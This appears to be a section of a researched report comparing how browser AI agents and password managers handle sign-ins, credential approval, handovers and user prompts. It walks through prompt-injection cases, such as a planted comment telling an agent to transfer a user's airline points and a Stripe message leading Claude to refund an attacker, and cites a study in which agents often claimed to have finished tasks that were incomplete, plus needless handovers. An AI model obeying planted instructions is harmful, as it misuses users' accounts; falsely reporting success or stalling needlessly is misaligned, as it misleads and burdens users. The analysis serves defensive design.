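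The gate has no effect on accounts where the user is already signed in, because the agent doesn't need a password there.

Suppose a user has an account at airline.example that holds 60,000 reward points. Chrome has saved the password, and the airline is not on the sensitive-site list. The user asks the agent whether Friday's flight is on time. While looking for the answer, the agent reads a traveller's comment with a planted instruction to transfer the points to a stranger.

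If the user is signed out, the airline shows the agent only its public pages. The agent can look up the flight number there without the account. To obey the comment, it would have to log in, and the picker would appear. The user asked only about a departure time and might wonder why Gemini is trying to sign in. If they close the picker, the points are safe and the agent can still answer the question.

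If the user logged in last week and the session is still active, the airline's home page may show Gemini the user's name, travel plans and points balance. The agent can also open the points-transfer page without a password, so Chrome doesn't need to show the picker.

| Step | Signed out, no permanent permission | Signed out, permanent permission | Signed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the airline's site | Public pages only | Public pages only | Name, trips and points may be visible |
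| Getting into the account | The user must choose a login | Chrome can log in without the picker | No login needed |
| Transferring the points | Possible only after the user's permission, and subject to Chrome's checks on actions | Subject only to Chrome's checks on actions | Subject only to Chrome's checks on actions |

In the last two columns, the User Alignment Critic should veto the transfer, because it has nothing to do with a flight's departure time. Chrome should also ask the user before it submits the form. But these checks depend on a model's judgement. The sign-in gate is more predictable, but it doesn't apply when there is an active session or a permanent permission.

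The sign-in check may rarely apply to the user's email account. Auto browse requires a Google subscription, so its users will usually already be signed in to their Google account, which for many people includes Gmail. The agent then doesn't need to sign in to reach the mailbox, so the check won't stop it.

Logging out of an account before starting a task restores the sign-in check, unless the user has given permanent permission. This is inconvenient, and few people are likely to do it for every account the task doesn't need.

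### OpenAI's logged-out mode

In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI gave the agent no access to saved passwords or autofill data, so Atlas needed no picker. If a site required a login, users had to sign in themselves. This avoided any risk from permanent permissions but interrupted tasks that Chrome's agent could have continued after one click.

Withholding passwords did not protect accounts that were already signed in, so Atlas also had the logged-out mode that Willison praised. Without the browser's cookies, the agent in the example would not have been signed in to the airline's site, even if the user was signed in to it elsewhere in Atlas. The agent could still have checked the flight, but if it had followed the planted instruction, it would have had no access to the user's account.

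The mode was of little use for tasks that depend on an account, such as finding an old invoice or changing a booking. To let the agent use their sessions for these tasks, users had to approve access or choose the logged-in mode. They therefore had to judge beforehand whether a task needed an account, whereas with Chrome's picker the question comes up only when the agent reaches a login page.

OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas, so neither safeguard exists in its original form in late 2026. ChatGPT's cloud browser comes closest. It can't use the passwords or sessions in the user's own browser, but it keeps its own sessions between tasks. OpenAI's Chrome extension uses the user's existing sessions, so it has the same gap as auto browse.

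Chrome also handles autofill differently from Atlas. Chromium includes a second picker, in which the user chooses a saved suggestion for each kind of data a form needs. A comment in the file gives payment information as an example of sensitive data that an agent may enter with the user's permission. Chrome's developers have therefore at least planned for the agent to use stored payment details, though the comment doesn't show that Google has made this available. Unlike the login picker, this one has no option in its reply for permanent permission.

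### Gemini Spark in a local or remote browser

With Gemini Spark, the accounts the agent can reach also depend on where the browser runs. The table compares Spark with the other agents.

| Agent | Sessions from the user's own browser | Saved passwords from that browser |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | Available | Available with permission |
| Spark in the local browser | Available | Available with permission |
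| Spark in the remote browser | Not available | The user has to sign in |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Not available | Not available |
| Atlas in logged-in mode, until August 2026 | Available | Not available |
| Atlas in logged-out mode, until August 2026 | Not available without approval | Not available |

The first time Spark needs to browse on a computer, Chrome asks for permission to connect to it. After that, Spark asks for confirmation before each web task. In the local browser, it can use every site where the user is signed in. Google gives loyalty programmes as an example of accounts that Spark can sign in to with a saved login.

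If the user closes their laptop while Spark is checking a booking in their airline account, Spark may continue in the remote browser. The airline's site will then require a login, and the task will stop until the user takes over. The password now blocks Spark from an account it could use a minute earlier, although the user did not change its permissions.

Spark's remote browser stores browsing data separately from Chrome on the user's computer. If the user signs in to a site in the remote browser and the session persists after the task, logging out on the computer might not end it.

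Clicking Stop in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing there, but Gemini then tries to continue the task and may switch to the remote browser or use another tool. To cancel the task completely, the user has to click Stop in Spark's text box.

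## Signing in through a separate password manager

Google makes Chrome, its password manager and the agent, so it could build one login action that connects all three. Password managers from companies such as 1Password have to work with other companies' agents and browsers. They must identify the program requesting a login, then enter the password on the page without giving it to that program.

Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, says that without such a connection, the agent stops at a login page and users often give it their password to keep the task going. Wang adds that copies of the password can then remain in prompts and logs, where the user has little control over them.

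### The first version, with Browserbase

Browserbase runs browsers on its own servers for AI agents. Its agent, Director, takes a task in ordinary words and carries it out in a headless browser, which has no window on the user's screen. 1Password's extension runs inside that remote browser, and the user approves logins in the 1Password app on their own computer.

The user first pairs the two services. 1Password checks that its partner is really director.ai and sets up an encrypted channel between the app and Browserbase. A login then goes as follows:

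1. The agent asks over the channel for a login that matches the website.
2. The 1Password app finds the matching items and shows the user a prompt.
3. The user chooses an item if there are several, and approves it in the way they usually unlock 1Password, such as with a fingerprint.
4. The app encrypts the login and sends it to the extension in the remote browser.
5. The extension enters the details the form needs and signs in.

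The table shows what each party can see along the way.

| Step | User, in the 1Password app | Agent's model | Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Who is asking, and a suggested login | The login page | The request |
| Approval | All matching logins | Nothing from the vault | Possibly whether a matching login exists, even if the user refuses |
| Delivery | Nothing further | Nothing | Encrypted data |
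| Filling | Nothing further | Not the password, according to 1Password | It runs the browser where the extension enters the password |
| After sign-in | Nothing further | The user's account on the website | The signed-in browser |

End-to-end encryption protects the password on its way to the remote browser, but the extension has to decrypt it to enter it in the form. The extension does this on a machine that Browserbase controls, so the user has to trust the company with the password. Browserbase promises in *Secure credentials for AI agents* that passwords do not appear in its logs. The two sides exchange new keys after every login, so that somebody who broke into the channel later could not decrypt earlier logins.

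Browserbase and 1Password give conflicting accounts of record-keeping. Browserbase advertises a detailed log inside 1Password of when, where and how the agent used each login, but 1Password describes such logs in its documentation as a future feature. 1Password's account is probably more reliable, because 1Password would have to provide the log.

Browserbase's *Set up 1Password Nightly Autofill for Director* has users install a pre-release version of 1Password, which Browserbase recommends only for testing and development.

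### What the user approves for Claude

In *1Password for Claude*, Cohen and Culea (2026) announced a version for Anthropic's agent on 16 July. Claude works in the browser on the user's own Mac, so the password does not have to go to a remote machine before the extension fills it in.

The Claude and 1Password apps pair once. 1Password uses the Mac's code-signing system to check that the program asking is on its list of trusted partners and that Anthropic published it. This keeps another program on the computer from posing as Claude. Each new agent session then gets its own cryptographic keys, so one session cannot use a login that the user approved for another.

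When Claude needs a login, the 1Password app shows the user the requested access, with a matching item already selected. Claude can add a short reason for the request. The user can approve the item, choose a different one, add others or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the user confirms the choice with biometrics, so Claude cannot approve its own request by clicking a button in the browser.

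1Password treats everything in Claude's request as an unverified claim. It displays Claude's reason for the request as plain text, so that a malicious request cannot imitate 1Password's own buttons or messages. The reason can still be false, since a hijacked agent could ask for a shop login "to check a delivery" and then change the delivery address. The name of the login is better evidence, because it comes from the user's vault and shows which account Claude would enter.

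Like Chrome's password manager, the extension fills in a login only on a page that matches the websites saved with that login, even if the user has approved the request.

### When Claude's access ends

Claude can use the approved logins for one session. The extension keeps them encrypted in the computer's memory and deletes them when Claude reports that the task is complete or when the browser closes. If neither happens, it deletes them after nine hours, so a login approved for a task that then stalls could stay available for that long.

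The number of prompts depends on how many logins the user approves at once. ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* reported that Claude can work across several sites in a task without a prompt at each step. Anthropic says the user gets a prompt each time Claude needs a login. Both can be true if the user adds several logins to the first request. Claude can then use those logins for the rest of the session but has to ask for any others.

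Unlike Chrome's picker, 1Password has no option for permanent permission. As with Chrome, however, the website's own session may outlast the task.

### How the extension fills in the login

The password has to be on the page briefly, and Claude could see it if it took a screenshot, so Claude stops reading the page while the extension works. The extension enters the login, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it did, the login form should be gone by the time Claude looks again.

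If a submission fails, for instance because the site also requires the user to tick a box, the extension clears everything it entered before reporting the failure to Claude. Cohen and Culea add that, after filling in the form, 1Password checks that no secret is exposed on the page. They do not describe what happens if a site accepts the login and then displays the password on the next page.

Submitting the form immediately also gives Claude no chance to click a button that reveals the password. But the protection depends on Claude pausing. A browser extension normally can't stop another extension from reading a page, so 1Password presumably relies on Anthropic's software to pause Claude. 1Password lists trust in the Claude app among the risks it accepts. It points out that a compromised app would still need the user's approval for every login, though the app might be able to read a password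 during an approved login.

Claude does learn the login's title, the username or email address, and the websites saved with it. 1Password records each approval in the account's item usage history. That history would help the user find out, for example, that Claude used their shop account on Tuesday, but not what it ordered.

On 22 October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends this kind of login to agents from Meta, OpenAI and other companies. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over to your preferred AI agent* reported that the product already worked with ChatGPT Work, among others. But 1Password was still inviting people to join a waitlist and said it would tell them when their agent was ready.

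### One-time codes

Many sites ask for a six-digit code as well as a password. If an app generates the code, the app and the website share a secret key. Both calculate the code from this key and the number of 30-second periods since a fixed date, so they get the same result without exchanging a message.

1Password can store the secret key and fill in the code and password for Claude without Claude seeing either. If a code did leak, it would soon stop working, whereas a stolen password works until the user changes it. A thief with the secret key could produce new codes indefinitely, but the agent never needs the key.

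A person who reads a sign-in code from their phone takes a separate step to enter the account. With 1Password, one approval releases both the password and the code, so the user doesn't get another chance to reconsider the agent's request. The code still stops somebody who has stolen only the password.

1Password can't supply codes that a site sends by text message or email, so the user or the agent has to provide them, as in Chrome.

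### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website keeps the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the private one. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge. The password manager signs it with the private key, and the site uses the public key to check the signature.

The signature works only for that challenge and that site, so an agent that saw it could not use it to log in again. This makes passkeys attractive for agents, but 1Password does not yet support them in its Claude integration, which fills in only usernames, passwords and one-time codes. A passkey login has no password field, so 1Password would need a different way to ask for approval and pass the challenge to the vault. Federated logins, such as "Sign in with Google", may not work properly either.

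Passkeys are the safest login method, but they currently require the most help from the user. If an account has only a passkey, the user has to sign in before Claude can continue.

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that develops the passkey standards, announced a working group on 28 April to develop a common approach to authentication for agents. According to *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the alliance wants people to be able to let an agent sign in without giving it their raw credentials, and to see and revoke that access. A shared standard could spare each password manager from building a separate connection to every agent.

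### Bitwarden, Proton Pass and Dashlane

Other password managers give agents very different kinds of access. Bitwarden's Agent Access SDK, a toolkit for developers, is closest to 1Password's design. Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* describes an agent that sends an encrypted request for one credential. The user approves the request in a command-line program, which then passes the credential to a new process as an environment variable, a named value that software receives when it starts.

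The password does not have to appear in the agent's conversation, but the new process can read it. If that process logs its variables and the agent reads the log, the model will see the password. The method suits scripts better than web pages. Bitwarden is still developing a browser extension and a connection to Browserbase. It calls the toolkit a very early alpha version and advises testing it with sample data.

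Bitwarden also offers a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which deliberately gives the model much more access. MCP is a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Through the server, an assistant can unlock the vault, retrieve passwords and one-time codes, and edit saved logins. Bitwarden says the credentials stay on the user's machine, but this can only be true if the model runs there too. It strongly recommends a local model, although its own demonstration used Claude.

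*How Bitwarden helps secure Agentic AI access to your credentials* (Babcock, 2026) recommends the toolkit for one-time tasks that need a particular login, and the MCP server for managing the vault. People who only want an agent to sign in to a website therefore have little reason to choose the MCP server.

Proton Pass uses access tokens, which let an agent retrieve logins from chosen vaults until the tokens expire. According to Proton's *How to use Pass access tokens*, the user selects the vaults, sets an expiry time between one hour and one year, and sends the agent a set of instructions. Proton doesn't describe any further approval for each login, or claim that the password stays hidden from the model.

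The agent has to give a reason each time it retrieves a login, and Proton logs the reason. A hijacked agent could give a plausible but false reason. The user can delete a token at any time, and it stops working immediately, but a password the agent has already read remains valid until the user changes it.

Proton describes the access as read-only, meaning the agent cannot create or edit items in the vault. This restriction does not limit what the agent can do on a website. Proton advises limiting agents to read-only access to financial data, but an ordinary bank password usually gives full access to the account. To follow this advice, a user would need a separate login with fewer rights, if the bank offers one.

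Dashlane does not let agents operate the vault by themselves and leaves logins and approvals to the user. It has tested its extension in several AI browsers and says autofill and passkeys work as usual. In one test, an AI assistant booked plane tickets while Dashlane handled the login and the forms. Dashlane doesn't say whether a person started the autofill, so it's unclear how much the user had to do.

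Dashlane argues that agents cannot extract passwords because the vault is isolated from web pages. This protects the stored passwords, but the extension still has to put a password on the page to fill in a form. Dashlane does not describe a pause like Claude's at that point. It is also experimenting with letting agents retrieve credentials through MCP, though it says it is not rushing. Dashlane's *Securing the human-agent future* presents an MCP server that connects audit logs and other data about credentials to companies' security tools.

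| Product | Who approves | Can the model read the password? | How long the access lasts | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | The user, for each request | No, according to 1Password | One session, up to nine hours | Each approval |
| Bitwarden Agent Access SDK | The user, for each credential | Not directly, but the process that receives it can | One request | Logging planned |
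| Proton Pass access tokens | The user, when creating the token | Probably, since the agent retrieves it | One hour to one year | Each retrieval, with the agent's reason |
| Dashlane extension | The user | Not from the vault | No separate access for agents | No agent log described |

The difference is greatest for repeated tasks. Suppose an agent downloads an invoice every Monday from a site that signs the user out each week. With 1Password, the user would answer 52 login prompts a year. With Proton, the user could create one token in January and see no more prompts until it expired. But if the agent retrieved an unrelated login from the same vault in March, the user would find out only by checking the log. Proton's approach is therefore safer if the user makes a separate vault for each task, with only the logins it needs.

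### Stolen passwords and misused accounts

1Password calls its design "zero-exposure" because the password never enters Claude's context. If this works as described, a hijacked agent can't leak the password, as with Chrome's login action. This is an advantage over typing the password into a chat.

In their descriptions of the integration, 1Password and Anthropic give no results from tests that tried to make a password appear in Claude's context. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* calls it an open question whether the design will withstand the prompt injection attacks that have already worked against AI browsers.

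As in the airline account example, an attacker may not need the password. Cohen and Culea give the example of a small business owner who asks Claude to look for unusual activity in Stripe, a payment service. The owner has a good reason to approve the login. But if a customer has planted an instruction in a message that Stripe displays, Claude will read it after signing in. If Claude obeyed, it might refund a payment to the attacker.

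Some sites also let a signed-in user change the account's email address without entering the password again. An attacker who got the agent to do this could take over the account.

1Password acknowledges this limit. It makes guarantees about how it stores, releases and fills in the login, but leaves the agent's behaviour after sign-in to the agent's maker. For Claude, Anthropic's screening and its ban on financial transactions therefore have to prevent the refund. Cohen and Culea write that Claude can complete a purchase, one of the tasks 1Password advertises, but Anthropic's current rules prohibit this.

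### Agents and an unlocked vault

Researchers at the security company Zenity have shown that a hijacked AI assistant may be able to reach a user's 1Password vault while the browser extension is unlocked. Hall and Sen (2026) responded for 1Password in January in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*. They called this a risk for the whole industry and stressed that it did not break 1Password's encryption, since the assistant could only do what the signed-in user could do.

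Hall and Sen also pointed out that the extension fills in logins only on matching sites and cannot export the whole vault at once. This limits how quickly an attacker could collect passwords, but one email or bank login may be enough to cause serious harm.

1Password added a setting that stops the unlocked extension from automatically signing in to the web version of the vault. Users have to change this setting themselves unless their employer manages it. Hall and Sen also recommended locking the extension when browsing untrusted content and turning on confirmation prompts for autofill.

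The July release added Agentic Mode, a protection that starts automatically when a compatible agent takes control of a tab. The extension removes its suggestions, save prompts and notifications from the page, and the agent can use only the logins the user has approved. Agentic Mode works even if the user has never connected 1Password to Claude.

Agentic Mode can also be inconvenient. According to 1Password's instructions, people who want to use the extension on other websites while Claude is working have to close Claude's tab group. The mode does not start if 1Password does not recognise the agent, so the user still depends on the settings that Hall and Sen recommended.

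## How control passes to the user and back

A password manager can finish a login once the user approves it, but users have to do some steps on the website themselves. For those steps, the agent has to stop, alert the user, wait, and work out where the task stands when it gets control back.

### Taking over in Chrome

During a task, Chrome marks the tab Gemini is using with an icon, and the user can work in other tabs. Google describes a handover as follows:

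1. Gemini reaches a step that the user has to complete, and a notification appears at the top of the browser.
2. The user clicks "Check your task" there, or "Switch tabs" next to the task in the chat.
3. On the task's tab, the user clicks "Take over task" and completes the step.
4. The user clicks "Resume" or "Give back task" in the Gemini chat, and Gemini continues.

The user can also take over without being asked, for example after noticing that Gemini has chosen the wrong dates. Google doesn't say that control returns automatically, so if a user pays for a flight and then forgets to hand the task back, Gemini presumably keeps waiting.

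In April 2026, Google's instructions did not include the plan that the user approves before a task, so Google probably added this step between then and August.

In Gemini Spark, the user opens the task's work panel, clicks "Remote browser" and takes over there, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. The user clicks "Go back to Gemini" to return control.

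### Takeover in OpenAI's agents

In ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has withdrawn, the user took control of the whole remote browser to log in. OpenAI captured no screenshots until the user returned control, so the model could not see a password as the user typed it. If the page showed a home address once screenshots resumed, the agent could read it, and the screenshot stayed in the conversation until the user deleted it.

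At first, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser did not let users take over. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported that the browser could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site required a login.

OpenAI added the secure sign-in form in August 2026. Before the form appears, a separate review model checks the request and the login's destination for signs of phishing. The user can view the site's address, a preview of the form and the live page. Notebookcheck reports that the form also accepts a two-factor code and works with password managers.

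The form lets the user fill in a few fields without operating the browser. OpenAI still lets the user take full control of the browser when ChatGPT gets stuck or the user asks to take over. ChatGPT then provides a link that opens the cloud browser on a phone or computer.

OpenAI's promise that the model can't see the login covers only the secure form. OpenAI doesn't say whether screenshots stop during a full takeover, as they did in ChatGPT agent. Google also doesn't say what Gemini can see during a takeover in Chrome. This matters for card numbers, because OpenAI tells users to keep them out of the chat but describes the secure form only for logins and security codes.

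The desktop app's built-in browser is simpler. The user and ChatGPT see the same page, and OpenAI says ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in.

### Watch mode

In watch mode, the agent performs the step itself, but only while the user keeps the page in view. Willison compared this to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel. Watch mode did not seem to start in his trial.

OpenAI used watch mode in ChatGPT agent and Atlas, but its current instructions for the cloud and desktop browsers do not mention it. The cloud browser is designed to keep working after the user closes the computer, and it pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation.

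On a bank's site, Atlas was supposed to stop when the user looked at another tab. If the cloud browser supports the same bank, its agent could read a year of statements overnight and stop only before a consequential action, such as a transfer. The user could still refuse the transfer, but would not be there to notice the agent reading something it didn't need.

### Steps that need a person

Some handovers follow from the vendor's rules and others from the website's.

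| Step | Who requires a person | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Final payment | Google, in auto browse | Checks the order and pays |
| Accepting terms of service | Google, in auto browse | Reads and accepts the terms |
| Creating an account | Google, in auto browse | Completes the registration |
| Entering a username and password | OpenAI, in the cloud browser | Fills in the secure form |
| Entering a code sent by text message | The website | Types the code |
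| Passing a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots | The website | Solves the puzzle |

Google is not consistent about payments. It lists them among the steps that Gemini may hand to the user in auto browse, and *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* also says Spark hands the task back for payments. But Spark's help page lists purchases among the actions that need only a confirmation, and mentions the user taking over to enter payment details. Perhaps Spark can place an order if the shop already has the user's card details.

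A site's own requirements can stop an agent even when the agent's maker would have let it continue. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer had to solve several CAPTCHAs to enter Apple's dashboard for affiliate links. The CAPTCHAs confirmed that a person was present, but ChatGPT then used the account to collect the data.

Some websites block automated browsers. OpenAI warns that a site may block the cloud browser even if the site works in the user's own browser. Taking over may not help, because the site may block the cloud browser no matter who is operating it. The user then has to start again in their own browser.

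One-time codes cause fewer interruptions if the site keeps the user signed in. The MacStories reviewer logged in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use both sessions from a Mac. In *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, Kanchwala (2026) advises Indian users to keep the agent away from any portal that asks for a one-time code. She recommends the agent for tedious chores where a mistake takes two minutes to fix.

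### What reviewers saw

In TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI*, Spark mostly stopped near the end of a task. It compared televisions at four shops, put one in the cart and waited for approval. It filled in a child's library card application and stopped before submitting it. For a family day out, it prepared museum tickets and asked for approval, but apparently reserved a restaurant table before asking.

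MacStories had more trouble with the cloud browser. The feature did not work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some sites' security measures prevented the login. At other times, ChatGPT asked the reviewer to take over, but the controls were frozen or the login panel never appeared. If the user can't take over when asked, the task can only wait or end.

TechRadar's tasks apparently needed few new logins, while MacStories concentrated on sites that require them. Each review covers only a handful of tasks, and neither reviewer reports how long they took.

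Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) did measure time in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with CowPilot, an open-source agent that users can pause to take some steps themselves before letting it resume. Half of the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round-trip flight within a budget, and participants chose the rest.

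| Average per task | Standard tasks | Tasks chosen by participants |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| User's steps | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Agent's time | 93 seconds | 72 seconds |
| User's time | 24 seconds | 14 seconds |

The users' steps took between a sixth and a fifth of the total time. The averages may be too low, because the researchers also report 1,476 human actions in total, which would be about 3.7 per task. The participants were also already working with the agent, while somebody doing other work has to notice the alert, return to the page and remember the task.

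Participants stepped in to correct errors, to state preferences they had left out, or to help with dropdown menus and CAPTCHAs. Some regularly gave control back after a short correction. Others stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves, so how well the agent resumes would hardly matter for them.

### When the user returns late

A website's time limits keep running while the agent waits for the user. For example, an airline might hold a seat for 15 minutes, and Gemini might ask the user to pay while they are in an hour-long meeting. When they return, the seat may be gone or more expensive. The airline may also have logged them out, in which case they have to approve another login before the agent can rebuild the booking.

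The delay can also make an earlier decision wrong. If the user approved a flight at £180 and the price is now £240, the agent should ask again, because otherwise it could spend more than the user agreed to.

OpenAI promised in its launch post that ChatGPT agent would resume after an interruption without losing progress. On its help page, it acknowledged that if a takeover or the return of control failed, the agent might have to re-establish the run or prompt the user again.

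Google allows AI Pro subscribers up to 20 auto browse tasks a day and AI Ultra subscribers up to 200, according to its help page. Starting again after a basket expires would presumably count as another task towards that limit.

### Resuming on a changed page

When the user hands the task back, the page may differ from the one the agent last saw. The user may have paid, gone back a page or changed the delivery address. The agent has to infer from the page what the user did, and it might repeat a completed step or skip one the user left unfinished.

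None of the studies cited here measures how often agents make this mistake after a handover. The closest evidence comes from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, in which Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope when a website behaves unexpectedly. They ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal website and once with a change that a competent user could work around. The changes included server errors, outdated data and false messages that a page had saved the user's input.

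The average pass rate of six agents fell from about 56% to 33%. Human participants attempted 140 of the tasks, and their first-try pass rate fell from 76% to 66%. The models behind the agents included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so newer models may do better.

In 75% of failed runs, the agent declared that it had finished although a required change was missing. Pass rates fell most, by about 33 percentage points on average, when the agent had to abandon a blocked approach and try another, or check the result of its own action. They fell by about 14 points when the agent mainly had to keep track of which steps were done.

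After a handover, an agent has to keep track of the steps and check their results. Suppose the user fills in the card details, the bank declines the payment, and the user gives the task back without noticing. The agent should look for an order number before it reports success. If it assumes the user completed the step, the user may not learn that the payment failed until the parcel doesn't arrive.

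An agent could reduce this risk by reloading the page and comparing it with the goal of the handover. The user can help with a short message such as "paid, now download the receipt", since the agent may not have seen what they did.

### Handovers the agent didn't need

Google lists needless handovers among the mistakes Gemini may make. A needless handover burdens the user more than a needless confirmation, because the user has to do the work and then return the task to the agent. If the user is away, a step the agent could have completed in seconds can delay everything after it.

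Agents could become better at choosing when to ask. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user was about to step in, and used them in a live agent that participants rated 36.8% more useful than the ordinary version. However, the models were trained to predict when people choose to intervene, which can differ from when they need to, because a user may not notice a serious mistake in time to prevent it.

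### Scheduled tasks and several tasks at once

A scheduled task may start when nobody is there to take over. Suppose Spark downloads an invoice every Monday at 8 a.m. in its remote browser. The browser saves logins between sessions, but Google may delete them to protect the user's privacy. The next task would then stop at the login page until the user signed in again.

If the agent doesn't stop, a mistake can go further than it would if the user were watching. Google warns that offline users may be unable to stop an unintended action in a scheduled task, and advises against scheduling sensitive tasks. Scheduling best suits tasks that need neither a login nor a commitment, such as a daily news summary.

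Better notifications can shorten the wait. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) lists a 13 July change that made alerts more detailed when Spark needs input. Spark also stopped sending phone alerts to users who are already active in the task. A detailed alert lets someone on a train decide whether a request can wait until they get home.

Running tasks in parallel saves time only if they rarely need the user. If five tasks each need the user four times in 20 minutes, the user gets one request a minute on average. Some requests will arrive together, so the shopping basket in one task may expire while the user is paying in another.

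Spark can run up to 15 tasks at a time, and a scheduled task will not start if 15 are already running. Google doesn't say whether a task waiting for the user counts towards this limit. If it does, a few forgotten handovers could keep a scheduled task from starting.

### A trip booked on three sites

*Chrome's New AI Can Shop and Log In for You* (Captain, 2026) describes Google's demonstration of auto browse for planning a holiday. Tabriz had Gemini find her children's spring break in her Gmail, search for safari packages and lodging, and present options for her to review. To buy such a trip, she would still have to complete each site's login, forms and payment.

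Suppose a user wants a flight, a hotel room and a rental car from three websites. The user has an account and a saved password for each site but is signed out of all three. The airline sends a code by text message at login, and the hotel's site shows a CAPTCHA. The user must make each payment personally and accepts the terms at the same time.

The counts below are illustrative and do not come from a product test. With "ask every time", the agent asks before it opens a site, signs in or submits the traveller's details. With permanent sign-in grants, it does not ask before signing in. With plan approval, the user agrees once to the three sites and the details the agent will enter there, but still approves each login.

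| Interruption | Ask every time | Permanent sign-in grants | Plan approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Opening a site | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Approving a login | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Submitting traveller details | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Entering the code and solving the CAPTCHA | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accepting terms and paying | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 9 |

Combining plan approval with permanent sign-in grants would reduce the total to six. Five of those are handovers, which neither setting can remove.

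Chrome's rules fall between these settings. The user approves a plan, but Gemini is also meant to ask before it submits each form. Google does not name travel sites among its sensitive categories, so opening one should not cause a prompt. Under the same assumptions, Chrome would interrupt the user 12 times, or nine times with permanent grants.

Reducing interruptions saves the user little time if the handovers remain. Suppose each confirmation takes 10 seconds and each handover takes a minute. The user would spend 6 minutes 30 seconds on the trip with "ask every time" and 5 minutes 40 seconds with plan approval. Plan approval would remove over a third of the interruptions but save only about 13% of the user's time.

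The difference is larger for someone who is doing something else. If they take three minutes to notice each request, the trip waits 42 minutes for them with "ask every time" and 27 minutes with plan approval.

The order of the payments matters too. If the user pays for the flight before the agent has secured a room, they could end up with a ticket and nowhere to stay. The agent could instead prepare all three bookings and ask for the payments together. But if each site takes 10 minutes, the flight will have been in the basket for 20 minutes by the time the car is ready, and an airline that holds seats for 15 minutes will have released the seat.

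### Users with disabilities

People who find websites hard to use may have the most to gain from a browser agent, but a handover sends them back to the website. A blind user might ask Gemini to book a flight because the airline's site works badly with a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud. If Gemini stops at the payment form, the user has to fill it in, possibly before the hold on the seat expires. A visual CAPTCHA can end the task if the site offers no accessible alternative.

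*Morae* (2025) describes a field study in which four blind or low-vision people used an open-source agent for their own tasks. It argues that existing agents are designed for users who can follow the actions on the screen. The paper's own agent, also called Morae, pauses when the user has a choice to make and presents the options in an accessible form. Users can check the result after the agent has finished.

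This design works for choices and confirmations, but not for steps that the user must perform on the website. For a blind user, a payment confirmation in ChatGPT's chat may therefore be much easier than a takeover in Chrome, though a sighted user might find both quick. A takeover in a remote browser could be harder still if the browser streams the page as images, because a screen reader can't read text in images directly.

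Similar problems can affect people who have difficulty using a mouse or keyboard. Google does not yet offer auto browse in Live, Gemini's spoken conversation mode, so these users need another way to enter requests and click the takeover buttons. If they can't complete a step themselves, they may have to ask someone else to do it, which can mean sharing a card number or one-time code.

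## How well people review what the agent asks

OpenAI's estimate of how much confirmations helped in Operator is right only if users caught about 98% of the mistakes the agent asked them about. Researchers have measured how people respond to such requests, first with browser warnings and more recently with AI agents.

### Browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt reported on more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to ordinary users. They counted how often people clicked through to the page despite the warning. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site.

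| Warning | Share clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | about 10% |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | about 25% |
| Firefox, SSL | about 33% |
| Chrome, SSL | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the malware and phishing warnings, so warnings can work. The high rate at which users ignored Chrome's SSL warnings is harder to interpret, because a legitimate site with a badly configured certificate triggers the same warning as an attack. According to WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013), the researchers thought either users were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was showing too many invalid ones. Google later redesigned the warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and most users then heeded it.

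Repetition can make people less attentive. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of warnings. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment in which Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles ones they already know.

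Agent prompts resemble SSL warnings more than malware warnings, because most of them concern something harmless. Chrome shows a malware warning when it has evidence that a page is harmful. It shows the sensitive-site dialog whenever the agent opens a listed bank, even if the user asked the agent to go to their own bank. Someone who has approved many such requests without trouble has little reason to study the next one.

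The click-through rates themselves don't apply to agent prompts. A browser warning interrupts a step the person has just taken, so they know why they want the page, whereas an agent's prompt concerns a step the model chose, perhaps while the user was working in another tab. However, most people can tell whether a hotel price or an email's recipient is right if the prompt shows it, while few can judge a certificate error.

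### Approval rates in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's published figures show how programmers respond to frequent prompts about technical commands, but not how often someone shopping or banking with a browser agent would make a mistake.

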